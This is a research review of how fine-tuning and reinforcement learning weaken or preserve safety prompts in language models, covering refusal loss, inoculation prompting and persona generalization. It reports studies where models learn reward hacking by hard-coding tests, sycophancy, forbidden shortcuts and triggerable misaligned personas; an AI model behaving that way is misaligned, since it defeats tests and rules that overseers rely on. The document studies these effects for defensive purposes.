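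At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models. They scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The change appeared at the last token of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer, where harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side. In models with weakened refusals, the separation between the two groups fell to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other models.

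The drift also happened early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, half of the separation had disappeared after 200 training examples. By then, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points, out of an eventual 22.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of forgetting, but it does not establish why refusals weaken, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The probes were also less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, so part of their near-perfect performance came from differences between the datasets.

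The result gives some reason to expect a safety prompt to help. The study cites earlier work in which safety prompts shifted the model's internal representations of requests toward refusal without making harmful requests easier to distinguish from harmless ones. If fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact and weakens a later step, a prompt that acts on that step might make up for the loss. The researchers leave for future work how to restore refusals.

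### A safety prompt in training and in testing

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a safety prompt by training Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K with five templates, the fixed text around each question. They trained for six passes over the data, with three random seeds. The plain chat template contained only the word "Question" and the usual markers around the user's turn. Another added Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. Of the other three, one left out the chat markers, one added Alpaca's generic instructions, and one did both.

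The researchers trained a model with each template and tested every trained model with all five, which separates the effect of the training template from that of the test template. For the safety test, they assembled 400 direct requests about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation, subjects on which fine-tuned models often fail. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the highest rating.

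With the safety prompt, the original model's attack success rate was 0.00%. When the researchers used the prompt in both fine-tuning and testing, the rate rose to 18.08% (standard deviation across seeds: 2.49 points). When they fine-tuned without the prompt and added it only for testing, the rate was 1.08% (standard deviation: 0.12 points). Chance differences between runs can't explain the gap between the two fine-tuned results.

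More surprisingly, the model trained with the safety prompt was safer without it. It gave harmful answers to only 6.83% of requests when the prompt was absent, and adding the prompt roughly tripled the odds of a harmful answer.

The researchers repeated the comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B. The table below uses the plain chat template as the default. Its last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how much the safety prompt lowers the log-odds of a harmful answer.

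| Model and training on GSM8K | Attack success without safety prompt | Attack success with safety prompt | Prompt effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 2.75% | 0.00% | infinite |
| Llama 2 7B, trained without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% | 2.43 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% | −1.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 27.25% | 0.75% | 3.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained without safety prompt | 22.75% | 4.50% | 1.83 |
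| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained with safety prompt | 36.25% | 27.00% | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 50.00% | 4.50% | 3.06 |
| Mistral 7B, trained without safety prompt | 77.25% | 19.00% | 2.67 |
| Mistral 7B, trained with safety prompt | 74.00% | 48.00% | 1.13 |

In all three models, training with the safety prompt weakened its effect much more than training without it. The losses that remained after training without the prompt had different causes. Mistral's default refusals became much weaker, while the prompt kept most of its influence. Even if the prompt had kept all its influence, the weaker default would have raised prompted attack success from 4.5% to about 14%. The observed rate was 19%.

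In GPT-3.5, by contrast, default refusals improved slightly, but attack success with the prompt rose from 0.75% to 4.50%, so the loss came from the prompt becoming less effective. These figures are somewhat uncertain because 0.75% of 400 requests is only three answers, and the experiments on GPT-3.5 and Mistral were not repeated with different seeds.

### "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing"

Based on this result, Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and then including one when people use the model, an approach they call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. Developers normally keep the template the same throughout instead, because a model usually performs best on inputs that look like its training data.

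The researchers reasoned that the same applies to bad habits. If a model learns from harmless examples to answer whatever anyone asks, the habit should appear most strongly under the template used in that training. The method therefore deliberately switches to a different template afterward. It depends on the model combining the new skill with the safety prompt, though it never saw the two together in this training. Lyu and colleagues call this compositional generalization and say that its mechanism is not well understood.

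Training with the safety prompt may turn it into a cue for answering rather than refusing, since every training example pairs it with a full answer to a math problem. The exact wording does not seem essential, because the Llama and GPT-3.5 models trained with Meta's safety prompt also became noticeably less safe under two other safety prompts.

The mismatch somewhat lowers performance on the new task. When tested with the safety prompt, Llama solved 30.00% of the math problems after training without the prompt and 33.51% after training with it. The original model had solved 6.52% under the same prompt, so training without it still gave 87% of the improvement that training with it did. For GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the difference was less than one point. It was much larger when Llama was trained with Alpaca's instructions around each problem and then tested with the safety prompt, where it solved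 21.76%.

Stopping the usual training early did not achieve the same balance. Accuracy and attack success generally rose together when training and testing used the same template, while using different templates kept attack success low throughout.

The advice also worked on other data. ChatDoctor, a set of about 100,000 real conversations between patients and doctors, is the closest match to the pharmacy's customer assistant. Under the safety prompt, attacks on the original Llama succeeded 1.05% of the time. Training on ChatDoctor raised that rate to 3.75% if the training included the prompt and 1.50% if it did not. After training on OpenOrca, a large collection of questions with explained answers, the rate was 21.50% with the prompt included in training and 2.50% without it. Leaving out the prompt also improved the OpenOrca model's score on easy school science questions from 53% to 66%,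 though this experiment was a single run.

These results are limited to models from 2023. The protection also depends on the developer controlling the prompt, because a user who can remove it gets the weaker default behavior, which had an attack success rate of 11.00% in the main Llama experiment. The protection is also weaker against deliberate attacks. When the researchers added character strings optimized to defeat refusals, attacks under the safety prompt succeeded 2% of the time against the original model and 15% of the time against the one trained with the plain chat template.

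The advice may not extend to rules that exist only in the prompt. Llama 2 refused nearly all of the 400 requests by default, so its safety prompt reinforced existing behavior. The pharmacy's rule about doses is different, because without the prompt its original model named a dose more than half the time. The nearest comparison is Mistral, which gave fully harmful answers to half of the requests by default. Mistral also had the highest attack success rate of the models tested when the advice was followed, at 19%.

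### Adding safety examples

Another common defense is to add harmful requests paired with safe answers to the training data. In Qi and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3.5, adding 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced the share of fully harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement, so the rate remained above the original model's 5.5%.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether adding safety examples makes the choice of template unimportant. They added 2,483 examples to GSM8K, always in the same template as the math problems. This nearly eliminated successful attacks on the 400 direct requests. Llama's attack success rate was 2.50% with the safety prompt in both training and testing, and 0.75% with the prompt in testing only.

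The safety examples were mostly short, direct requests, much like those in the test. So the researchers wrote 100 requests that begin as math problems and end by asking for something dangerous. In one, a calculation about beer for a party turns into a request for a post promoting a drunk-driving contest. The table gives the attack success rates on these requests when the safety prompt was present in testing.

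| Safety prompt in training | Without safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 38% | 12% |
| Absent | 5% | 4% |

The original model's rate was 0%. On requests unlike the safety examples, leaving the prompt out of training helped more than adding nearly 2,500 examples did. However, this was a single run with 100 requests, which is too few to distinguish 5% from 4%.

Safety examples seem to work better when they look like the rest of the training data. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite safety examples in the format and style of the user's dataset. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on data manipulated to make it less safe, adding the rewritten examples kept attack success below 1% on one test, while other ways of mixing in safety data left it between 5% and 84%. This fits the results on templates, since in both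 cases training has the strongest effect on inputs that resemble the training examples.

A developer can use the same tendency to strengthen a prompt. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that repeats the advice of Lyu and colleagues, also describes a method called BackdoorAlign. The company training the model puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before only a few safety examples in the data, then adds the same prefix whenever someone uses the model. According to the survey, 11 such examples restore safety to nearly its original level. The training includes a safety prefix, but only with safe answers, so the model doesn't practice ordinary tasks with the prefix present.

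*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reverses this advice by training with a safety prompt and testing without it. The training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, and it reduced unsafe output in a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters. Lyu and colleagues aim to keep a side effect of math training from affecting the prompted model, while Latif and colleagues aim to make safer behavior persist after the prompt is removed.

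### When the training itself teaches compliance

Fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model only slightly more likely to answer harmful requests. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B directly to accept harmful requests, using examples with no system prompt. They then compared the trained model with the original under no system prompt, a safety prompt to refuse harmful requests, and a malicious prompt to accept them.

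| System prompt in testing | Original model accepts | Trained model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Safety | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| Malicious | 76.1% | 100.0% |

The training followed the template advice by leaving out the safety prompt, which was added only in testing. The prompt still prevented about three quarters of the harmful answers. But the model accepted more than a quarter of harmful requests, which is not safe, while the original had accepted none. Leaving the prompt out of training can preserve much of its influence, but that may not be enough when the model's default has switched completely from refusing harmful requests to answering them.

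The prompt lowers acceptance by 73.8 points after training. It could not lower acceptance before training, because the original model accepted none of the requests even without it, so the difference does not show that training strengthened the prompt. Requests that the original model sometimes accepts would allow a fairer comparison.

Zhao and colleagues, like Lyu and colleagues, measured behavior with and without a safety prompt, so readers can separate the two kinds of loss. The probe study and *SKIN-DEEP* measured only default refusals. Qi and colleagues used each dataset's standard system prompt before and after training, so their results show a loss of refusals under a fixed prompt, but not whether the prompt's own contribution changed.

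### Why math problems harm safety in one study but not another

Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of math problems, made Llama 2 less safe under every template in the 2024 experiment. In the 2026 study, it weakened refusal in only one of the eight models. Among the other seven, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before the training and 0.3% afterward, with all three seeds.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different measurements. The 2026 study tested default refusals in each model's own chat template. The nearest equivalent in the 2024 grid is training and testing with the plain chat template, where attack success rose from 2.75% to 11.00%. That 8.25-point increase would have fallen short of the later study's 10-point threshold. The much larger rise, to 18.08%, occurred when the same safety prompt was used in both training and testing.

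The test requests also differ. The 2026 study used two established collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. On AdvBench, the 2024 model trained with the plain chat template barely changed, from 0.19% to 0.26%. The damage showed only on the 400 requests that Lyu and colleagues chose from subjects where fine-tuned models often fail.

The amount of training may also matter. Six passes through GSM8K's 7,473 training problems is about 44,800 examples, 28 times as many as in the 2026 recipe. But *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which used harmless examples selected for the damage they do, found that harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and declined as the set grew. Harmfulness also rose at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

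Differences between models must account for some of the variation, because the 2026 study used the same recipe for each. OLMo-2-13B complied with 1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on GSM8K and with 24% to 36% afterward, while the other models hardly changed. But model differences can't explain all of the variation, because studies of Llama 2 7B also disagree. Eiras and colleagues found that GSM8K and six other task datasets were unlikely to make it harmful by accident when used in their normal format. In a study by He and colleagues, random math problems made it more harmful than random examples from general instruction datasets did.

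None of these comparisons varies the model, the template, the amount of training and the test requests separately, so we cannot yet say how much each contributes. For a developer, it is more useful to distinguish the loss of default refusals from the loss of the safety prompt's effect. Stable default refusals after training on math do not show that a safety prompt still works, especially if the prompt preceded every training example.

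## How the prompt used in training decides where a lesson applies

A safety prompt that preceded every math problem during training lost much more of its effect than one the developer left out of training. A model that learns a behavior under one prompt may or may not show it under others, and a developer can want either result. A pharmacy wants the model to give the correct return policy under every prompt, while a company whose model talks like a pirate under one prompt does not want that voice in its other products.

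### A quirk that spread beyond its prompt

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a lesson that spread when the company did not want it to. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, produced by a system prompt that asked for a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI trained its models for this personality with RL, and the reward for the style turned out to favor metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without those words.

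The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the word was about 78 times as frequent under the Nerdy prompt as elsewhere. But as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, even though the reward applied only when the prompt was present.

Equal proportional growth leaves the prompt effect, D, unchanged. A developer who monitored only D would have missed the problem.

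The quirk also spread through recycled answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which models learn from answers that earlier models wrote, and it found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data, but its account gives no estimate of how much of the spread came from RL and how much from recycled answers.

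### A default persona behind every prompt

Zhao and colleagues propose the Persona Hierarchy Model to explain why some lessons spread to other prompts and others don't. A chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when there is no system prompt. A system prompt calls up a local persona, but the default persona still influences the model's behavior. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes the default persona that all prompts share, and the lesson spreads. If the persona is far from the default, training mostly changes the local persona, and the lesson tends to stay with its prompt.

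To test this, the researchers defined the narrowness of a lesson:

narrowness = rate of the behavior under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly request the behavior. Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, for a narrowness of 16.6 points. When the same prompt accompanied examples of reward hacking, here code written to pass only the visible tests, the lesson spread completely, with rates of 69.0% under that prompt and 69.5% under others.

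The main experiment used 15 system prompts, including ones for an angel, a merchant and a competitor. Under each prompt, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with the user's answer to a math problem, and reward hacking. This produced 120 fine-tuned models.

Before any of this training, they measured how far each prompt's persona lay from the default. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt and averaged its middle-layer activations at the last input token. The distance is the cosine distance between each prompt's average and the average without a system prompt.

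Lessons taught under more distant prompts were narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract has "similarity" where its results show distance.) These correlations are fairly strong, but each is based on only 15 prompts, and some other property of unusual prompts could affect both measurements. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank prompts by how well they will confine a lesson, because it does not predict how far a given behavior will spread.

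They also used activation patching to look for where in the input the learned behavior is stored. This method runs the fine-tuned model but replaces its activations at chosen tokens with those of the original model. If the behavior becomes less frequent, the activations at those tokens were helping to produce it. The researchers patched either the tokens of the system prompt or the markers that open the model's turn, which are the same in every conversation.

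Narrow lessons depended more on the system prompt's tokens, while broad lessons depended more on the shared markers. In a model that had learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the markers at one middle layer lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%. The weakened refusals in the study of 138 fine-tuned models also appeared at the last of these markers, as one would expect if ordinary instruction data changes the default persona.

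### How earlier training makes later lessons spread

Zhao and colleagues tried to change the distance from the default to test whether it causes narrowness, which correlations can't show. They trained Qwen first with no system prompt and then under another prompt. The table gives the rate of each behavior under prompts other than the second-stage prompt, for cases where both stages taught the same behavior.

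| Behavior | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the first stage reduced the narrowness of goblin mentions from 63.5 points to 4.8 and that of reward hacking from 51.0 to 5.8. Much of this drop is expected, because the first stage had already taught the behavior under all prompts. The increase during the second stage is more informative. Without the first stage, the second stage left goblin mentions under other prompts at 0.4%, but after the first stage it raised them by 21.6 points. The corresponding increase for reward hacking was only 6.5 points, so the evidence there is weaker.

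Pairs of different behaviors avoid this problem. After a first stage that trained the model to mention goblins, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, although mentioning goblins is not obviously related to agreeing with wrong answers. The same first stage had moved the model's internal representations of the other prompts closer to the default. Narrowness fell in every pair, though by different amounts.

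In a more direct test, the researchers first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a given prompt as it would without one, without teaching any target behavior. For a prompt describing a playful mentor, the distance from the default fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Later lessons under that prompt then spread much further. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but less for goblin mentions, from 61.9 to 51.3.

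These figures can also change for other reasons. In a control run that aligned two unrelated personas with each other, the playful mentor's distance barely moved, but its narrowness fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking. The large drops above are bigger than these changes, but the smaller differences between alignment targets may not mean much.

The order of training therefore matters to a developer who wants behavior under different prompts to stay distinct. Suppose the pharmacy first trains on its staff's replies without a system prompt, then runs RL on refunds with its customer prompt. A bad habit from the refund training is then more likely to reach the version its pharmacists use. Context distillation may carry a similar risk, since it also brings default and prompted behavior together. However, it does so by changing the default behavior, which Zhao and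 colleagues did not test.

Narrowness measures where a new lesson appears, not whether an old prompt still works, since a model could mention goblins under every prompt and still refer every question about doses to a pharmacist. Most of the evaluation prompts were also unrelated to the trained behavior, whereas a safety prompt opposes it. That may be why training a model without a safety prompt and then adding one, as in Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, can preserve a new math skill without preserving as much harmful compliance.

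Later training can change what a prompt does while default behavior looks the same. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, neither trait appeared much by default. But when a system prompt asked only for the rubber-duck style, the model discouraged friendships in 45% of its answers to questions about them. The same prompts never had this effect on models that weren't trained on the documents. Testing only the default behavior and the requested style would have missed the change.

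### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting uses the training prompt to keep an unwanted trait out of the model's default behavior. When training examples show the trait, the developer adds an instruction that asks for it, then removes the instruction before people use the model.

The definition of the prompt effect helps explain why this could work. The SFT loss for a response y under a system prompt s can be written as

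−log p(y | s, x) = −log p(y | x) − D(x, y)

The loss on a response is smaller when the prompt already makes that response more likely. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to. A Spanish training answer then contributes about 4.6 to the loss without the instruction and 0.05 with it, counting only the choice of language. Because so little loss remains when the instruction is present, training with it should barely change the model's default language.

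In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterward answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary training produced Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

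The more serious application is reducing emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behavior and showed it without the prompt, probably because the prompt described malice in general rather than insecure code.

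Distance from the default persona might also explain these results, since an evil assistant is presumably far from a helpful one. But the prompt's meaning seems to matter too. In the insecure-code test, neither an irrelevant string nor a similar prompt that omitted the bad behavior prevented the misalignment. After Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The equivalent prompt for Alice, a character who writes in capitals, worked less well.

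Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied four kinds of flawed training data: code that cheats on tests, sycophantic math help, restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, and toxic but persuasive arguments. They put the instruction in the user's message because that harmed the model's abilities less. Even when every training solution cheated, two of the four coding instructions produced a model that solved more problems correctly than before training. All four worked better than the "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" method. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

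Wichers and colleagues also found a way to choose the instruction: the more strongly it brought out the unwanted behavior before training, the better it tended to work, as the loss formula predicts. The correlations in four tests were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. A fifth test failed because the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, never followed the request to cheat. The method can also be sensitive to wording. One instruction meant to reduce sycophancy told the model to behave as if the user's answer was right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective.

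Inoculation has similar benefits in larger and newer models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated the coding test on Qwen3.6-27B, using a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. The model hard-coded test answers on 96.3% of new problems after ordinary training and on 4.9% after inoculation. The paper also reports that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6.

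Inoculation has had mixed results in RL. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time in training and almost never once the researchers removed the inoculation instruction. In RL runs by Zhao and colleagues, the protection was only partial and varied, possibly because an instruction to cheat makes the model discover and practice the exploit more often.

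### Suppressed traits can return under similar prompts

Inoculation leaves the trait in the model, where a prompt can bring it out. In the coding test by Africa and Holmes, restoring the training instruction or a close variant brought hard-coding up to 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the original model under the same instruction. Inoculation therefore lowered the default rate of hard-coding but strengthened the instruction's effect.

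Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a trait trained in under one prompt can also be brought back by quite different prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a particular format. When the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was used in training, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers if tested without it. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many runs. A second training prompt confined the persona much better, so the wording of the training prompt affects how widely the trait appears.

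The cue for a behavior can be the format of the training data rather than a system prompt. In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data and added no inoculation. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data.

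*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to find such cues. A prompt brings back the suppressed behavior more strongly when the model's internal activations are closer to those the training prompt produces. Similarity between activations predicts this effect better than similarity between the prompts' text. This fits the persona model, except that distance is measured from the training prompt rather than from the default.

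Giving the trait an artificial label only partly helps. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned to associate risky behavior with a made-up quarantine token, but the ordinary words "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode" still increased misalignment. Africa and Holmes train a special token to represent the trait before fine-tuning, then delete it from the released model. In their main tests, an English description of the trait produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in models inoculated with ordinary words, and at most 8% of the time in models inoculated with the deleted token. The method failed to suppress sycophancy and harassment.

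On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, limits unwanted generalization in some models. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the trivia answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer triggered any misalignment. But on-policy training did not help Qwen3-32B, so a developer can't count on RL, which is usually on-policy, to confine a trait to the prompt it was trained with.

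### Prompts that forbid what the training teaches

A developer may create the opposite situation by accident, with a prompt that prohibits something the data or reward encourages. For example, some of the pharmacy's 10,000 staff replies might name a dose, and the company might train on them with its safety prompt in place. The original model named a dose 60% of the time without the prompt and 1% with it, so a reply that names a dose adds 0.51 to the loss without the prompt and 4.61 with it. The difference is about 4.09, which is the prompt effect with its sign reversed.

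The rule thus makes training push harder toward naming doses. Training can reduce the loss by making the model more likely to name doses everywhere, less responsive to this rule, or less responsive to system prompts in general. The loss doesn't determine which of these will happen.

The clearest evidence comes from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), which trained models with RL on tasks that offered a forbidden shortcut. The models were given the rules, but the reward depended only on completing the task. The tests used pairs of tasks that differed only in what the model was allowed to do. Under restricted permission, the original model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts, and the trained model in 25.0%. When the researchers instead penalized violations during training, the rate rose to 91.7%.

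The rules were in the prompt throughout training, so keeping a prompt in place during RL does not preserve the behavior it produces if breaking the rules earns more reward. The result does not show whether the model learned to ignore these particular permissions or rules in general. To find out, one would have to test the model on unrelated rules and compare it with a model trained on the same reward without the rules.

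Wichers and colleagues came closer to testing instruction following in general. They paired requests for bad behavior with good answers, so every training example contradicted its instruction. Performance on the tasks themselves did not fall significantly. Training on these contradictory examples lowered scores on a separate test of instruction following when the examples were Reddit arguments, but not when they were code.

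Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025 and Africa and Holmes summarize, uses the same kind of mismatch to the developer's advantage. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, and the developer then trains it on those answers under a prompt that permits misbehavior. The model practices behaving well where it would otherwise be more likely to misbehave. Tan and colleagues report that this reduced the exploitation of flawed goals in RL. The method might also teach the model to take prompts less seriously, if contradictory examples have that effect.

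### Narrow and broad honesty prompts

The same methods could shape good behavior, but the results are harder to predict. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then honestly said whether its answer was true. The honesty spread surprisingly far beyond such conversations. The researchers gave the model a goal, such as booking flights on one expensive airline, and told it to keep the goal secret. When they questioned it afterward, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

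They then repeated the training with three different system prompts. A narrow prompt told the model to admit factual errors, a broad one gave it an uncompromisingly honest persona, and a contrary one told it never to admit mistakes.

| Prompt during training | Effect on revealing secret goals |
|---|---|
| Narrow: admit factual errors | Fell to 0% in two of four tasks |
| Broad: uncompromising honesty | Rose in two of four tasks |
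| Contrary: do not admit mistakes | Rose in one of four tasks, with little effect overall |

The narrow prompt's result resembles inoculation, in which an instruction that already explains the training answers leaves the model less to learn about honesty in general. But the results for the other two prompts don't fit that account, which predicts that the broad prompt would also reduce the spread and that the contrary prompt would increase it most, because it made the honest answers most surprising. The broad prompt may have led the model to treat admitting errors as part of an honest character, which also covers being honest about secrets. Li and colleagues conclude that developers will probably need to test such prompts case by case.

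The researchers think a drop in obedience also contributed to the confessions, since revealing the secret goal meant disobeying the system prompt, but that it was unlikely to be the main cause. In a separate test of conflicts between system and user instructions, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers traced this drop to training on the deliberately wrong answers.

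## What reinforcement learning does to instructed and trained-in behavior

RL's effect on prompted behavior depends largely on the reward. The reward may not depend on the behavior at all, as with the pharmacy's refund grader, or it may be higher for responses that break a rule. Studies of whether good behavior survives RL have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they used different rewards.

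### Which behaviors RL changes

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the AI company's first open-weight model, borrows an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviors RL will strengthen. Suppose a fraction π of the model's responses to a task show some behavior, and their average reward is g standard deviations higher than that of the other responses, where the standard deviation is taken across all attempts at that task. Responses with the behavior then have an average advantage of g(1 − π) relative to the overall mean, and the others have −gπ.

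Training pushes each kind of response up or down in proportion to its share and its advantage. That gives π × g(1 − π) for the behavior and −(1 − π) × gπ for the alternatives. The difference between the two is the change in the behavior's log-odds at each step:

change in log-odds ≈ 2k × g × π(1 − π)

Here k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Behaviors with a positive g become more common, those with a negative g become rarer, and those with a g near zero stay at their starting level. Very rare and very common behaviors change slowly at first because π(1 − π) is only about 0.01 for a behavior that appears 1% or 99% of the time, compared with 0.25 for one that appears half the time.

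Reflection estimated k from a single run and used that value in a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79.

By this formula, a rule that doesn't affect the reward should survive. But g can differ from zero by accident, even when the grader doesn't score the rule. If referring a customer to a pharmacist uses up turns and makes the refund more likely to fail, the pharmacy's RL will discourage referrals. The formula also covers only the tasks used in training, and behavior learned on one task can spread to others. Reflection trained its model on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company reduced these by adding graders that penalized them.

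### Rewards that ignore the instruction

Early reasoning models were often poor at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 of them on MathIF, a set of 420 math problems. Each problem has one to three extra requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, a particular language or a ban on commas. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements in 50.7% of its answers, and the worst did so in 7.6%.

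On two general tests of instruction following, reasoning models also scored lower than ordinary chat models built from the same base. Compliance fell as the reasoning grew longer. Limiting the reasoning's length improved compliance but made the models' math answers less accurate. The researchers suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer.

These results are only indirect evidence about RL and system prompts. The requirements came from the user, and seven of the 23 models had learned to reason through SFT alone. The models also date from early 2025. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, GPT 5.4 followed nearly all the system rules, so a model can reason well and still obey them.

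Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *HIPO*. They took pairs of system prompts and user requests from a dataset by Mu and colleagues, and in half of the pairs the two conflicted. One judge score, from 0 to 1, measured how well a response followed the system prompt regardless of the user's request. Another measured how well it satisfied the user regardless of the system prompt. As a baseline for their own method, they trained four small models with RL on the user score alone.

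When the request conflicted with the system prompt, average compliance with the prompt fell from 0.60 to 0.50. This is unsurprising, because the models were rewarded for satisfying the user, which in these cases meant going against the prompt. When there was no conflict, the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged following the prompt, but compliance still fell from about 0.65 to 0.58. It fell in all four models in both conditions. However, each model trained on a mix of conflicting and compatible requests, so the conflicting ones may have caused both drops.

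OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) studied behavior that comes from training instead of a prompt. It examined the effect of documents added in midtraining, a stage between the initial training on general text and the later training for particular skills. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one version on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose to behave well, another on 230,000 in which they misbehave, and a third on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

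Afterward, the versions still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. But on most of the seven chat tests, the version trained on good examples did about as well as the one trained on bad examples, and on one test the version trained on bad examples behaved better. The three versions' average scores on tests of AI agents did not differ significantly.

OpenAI reports that the effects of the bad examples tended to disappear during the later training. But the documents had less influence on tests that were less similar to them, so some of their effect may never have appeared in the chat and agent tests. Most chat scores improved during RL in all three versions, and this improvement mattered more than which documents the model had seen.

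### Rewards that oppose the trained behavior

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when RL rewards a model for breaking rules it learned in earlier training. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, favor America, and avoid harm. The original model rarely chose the listed cheeses or American companies, so those two rules made it easy to see whether the training had worked.

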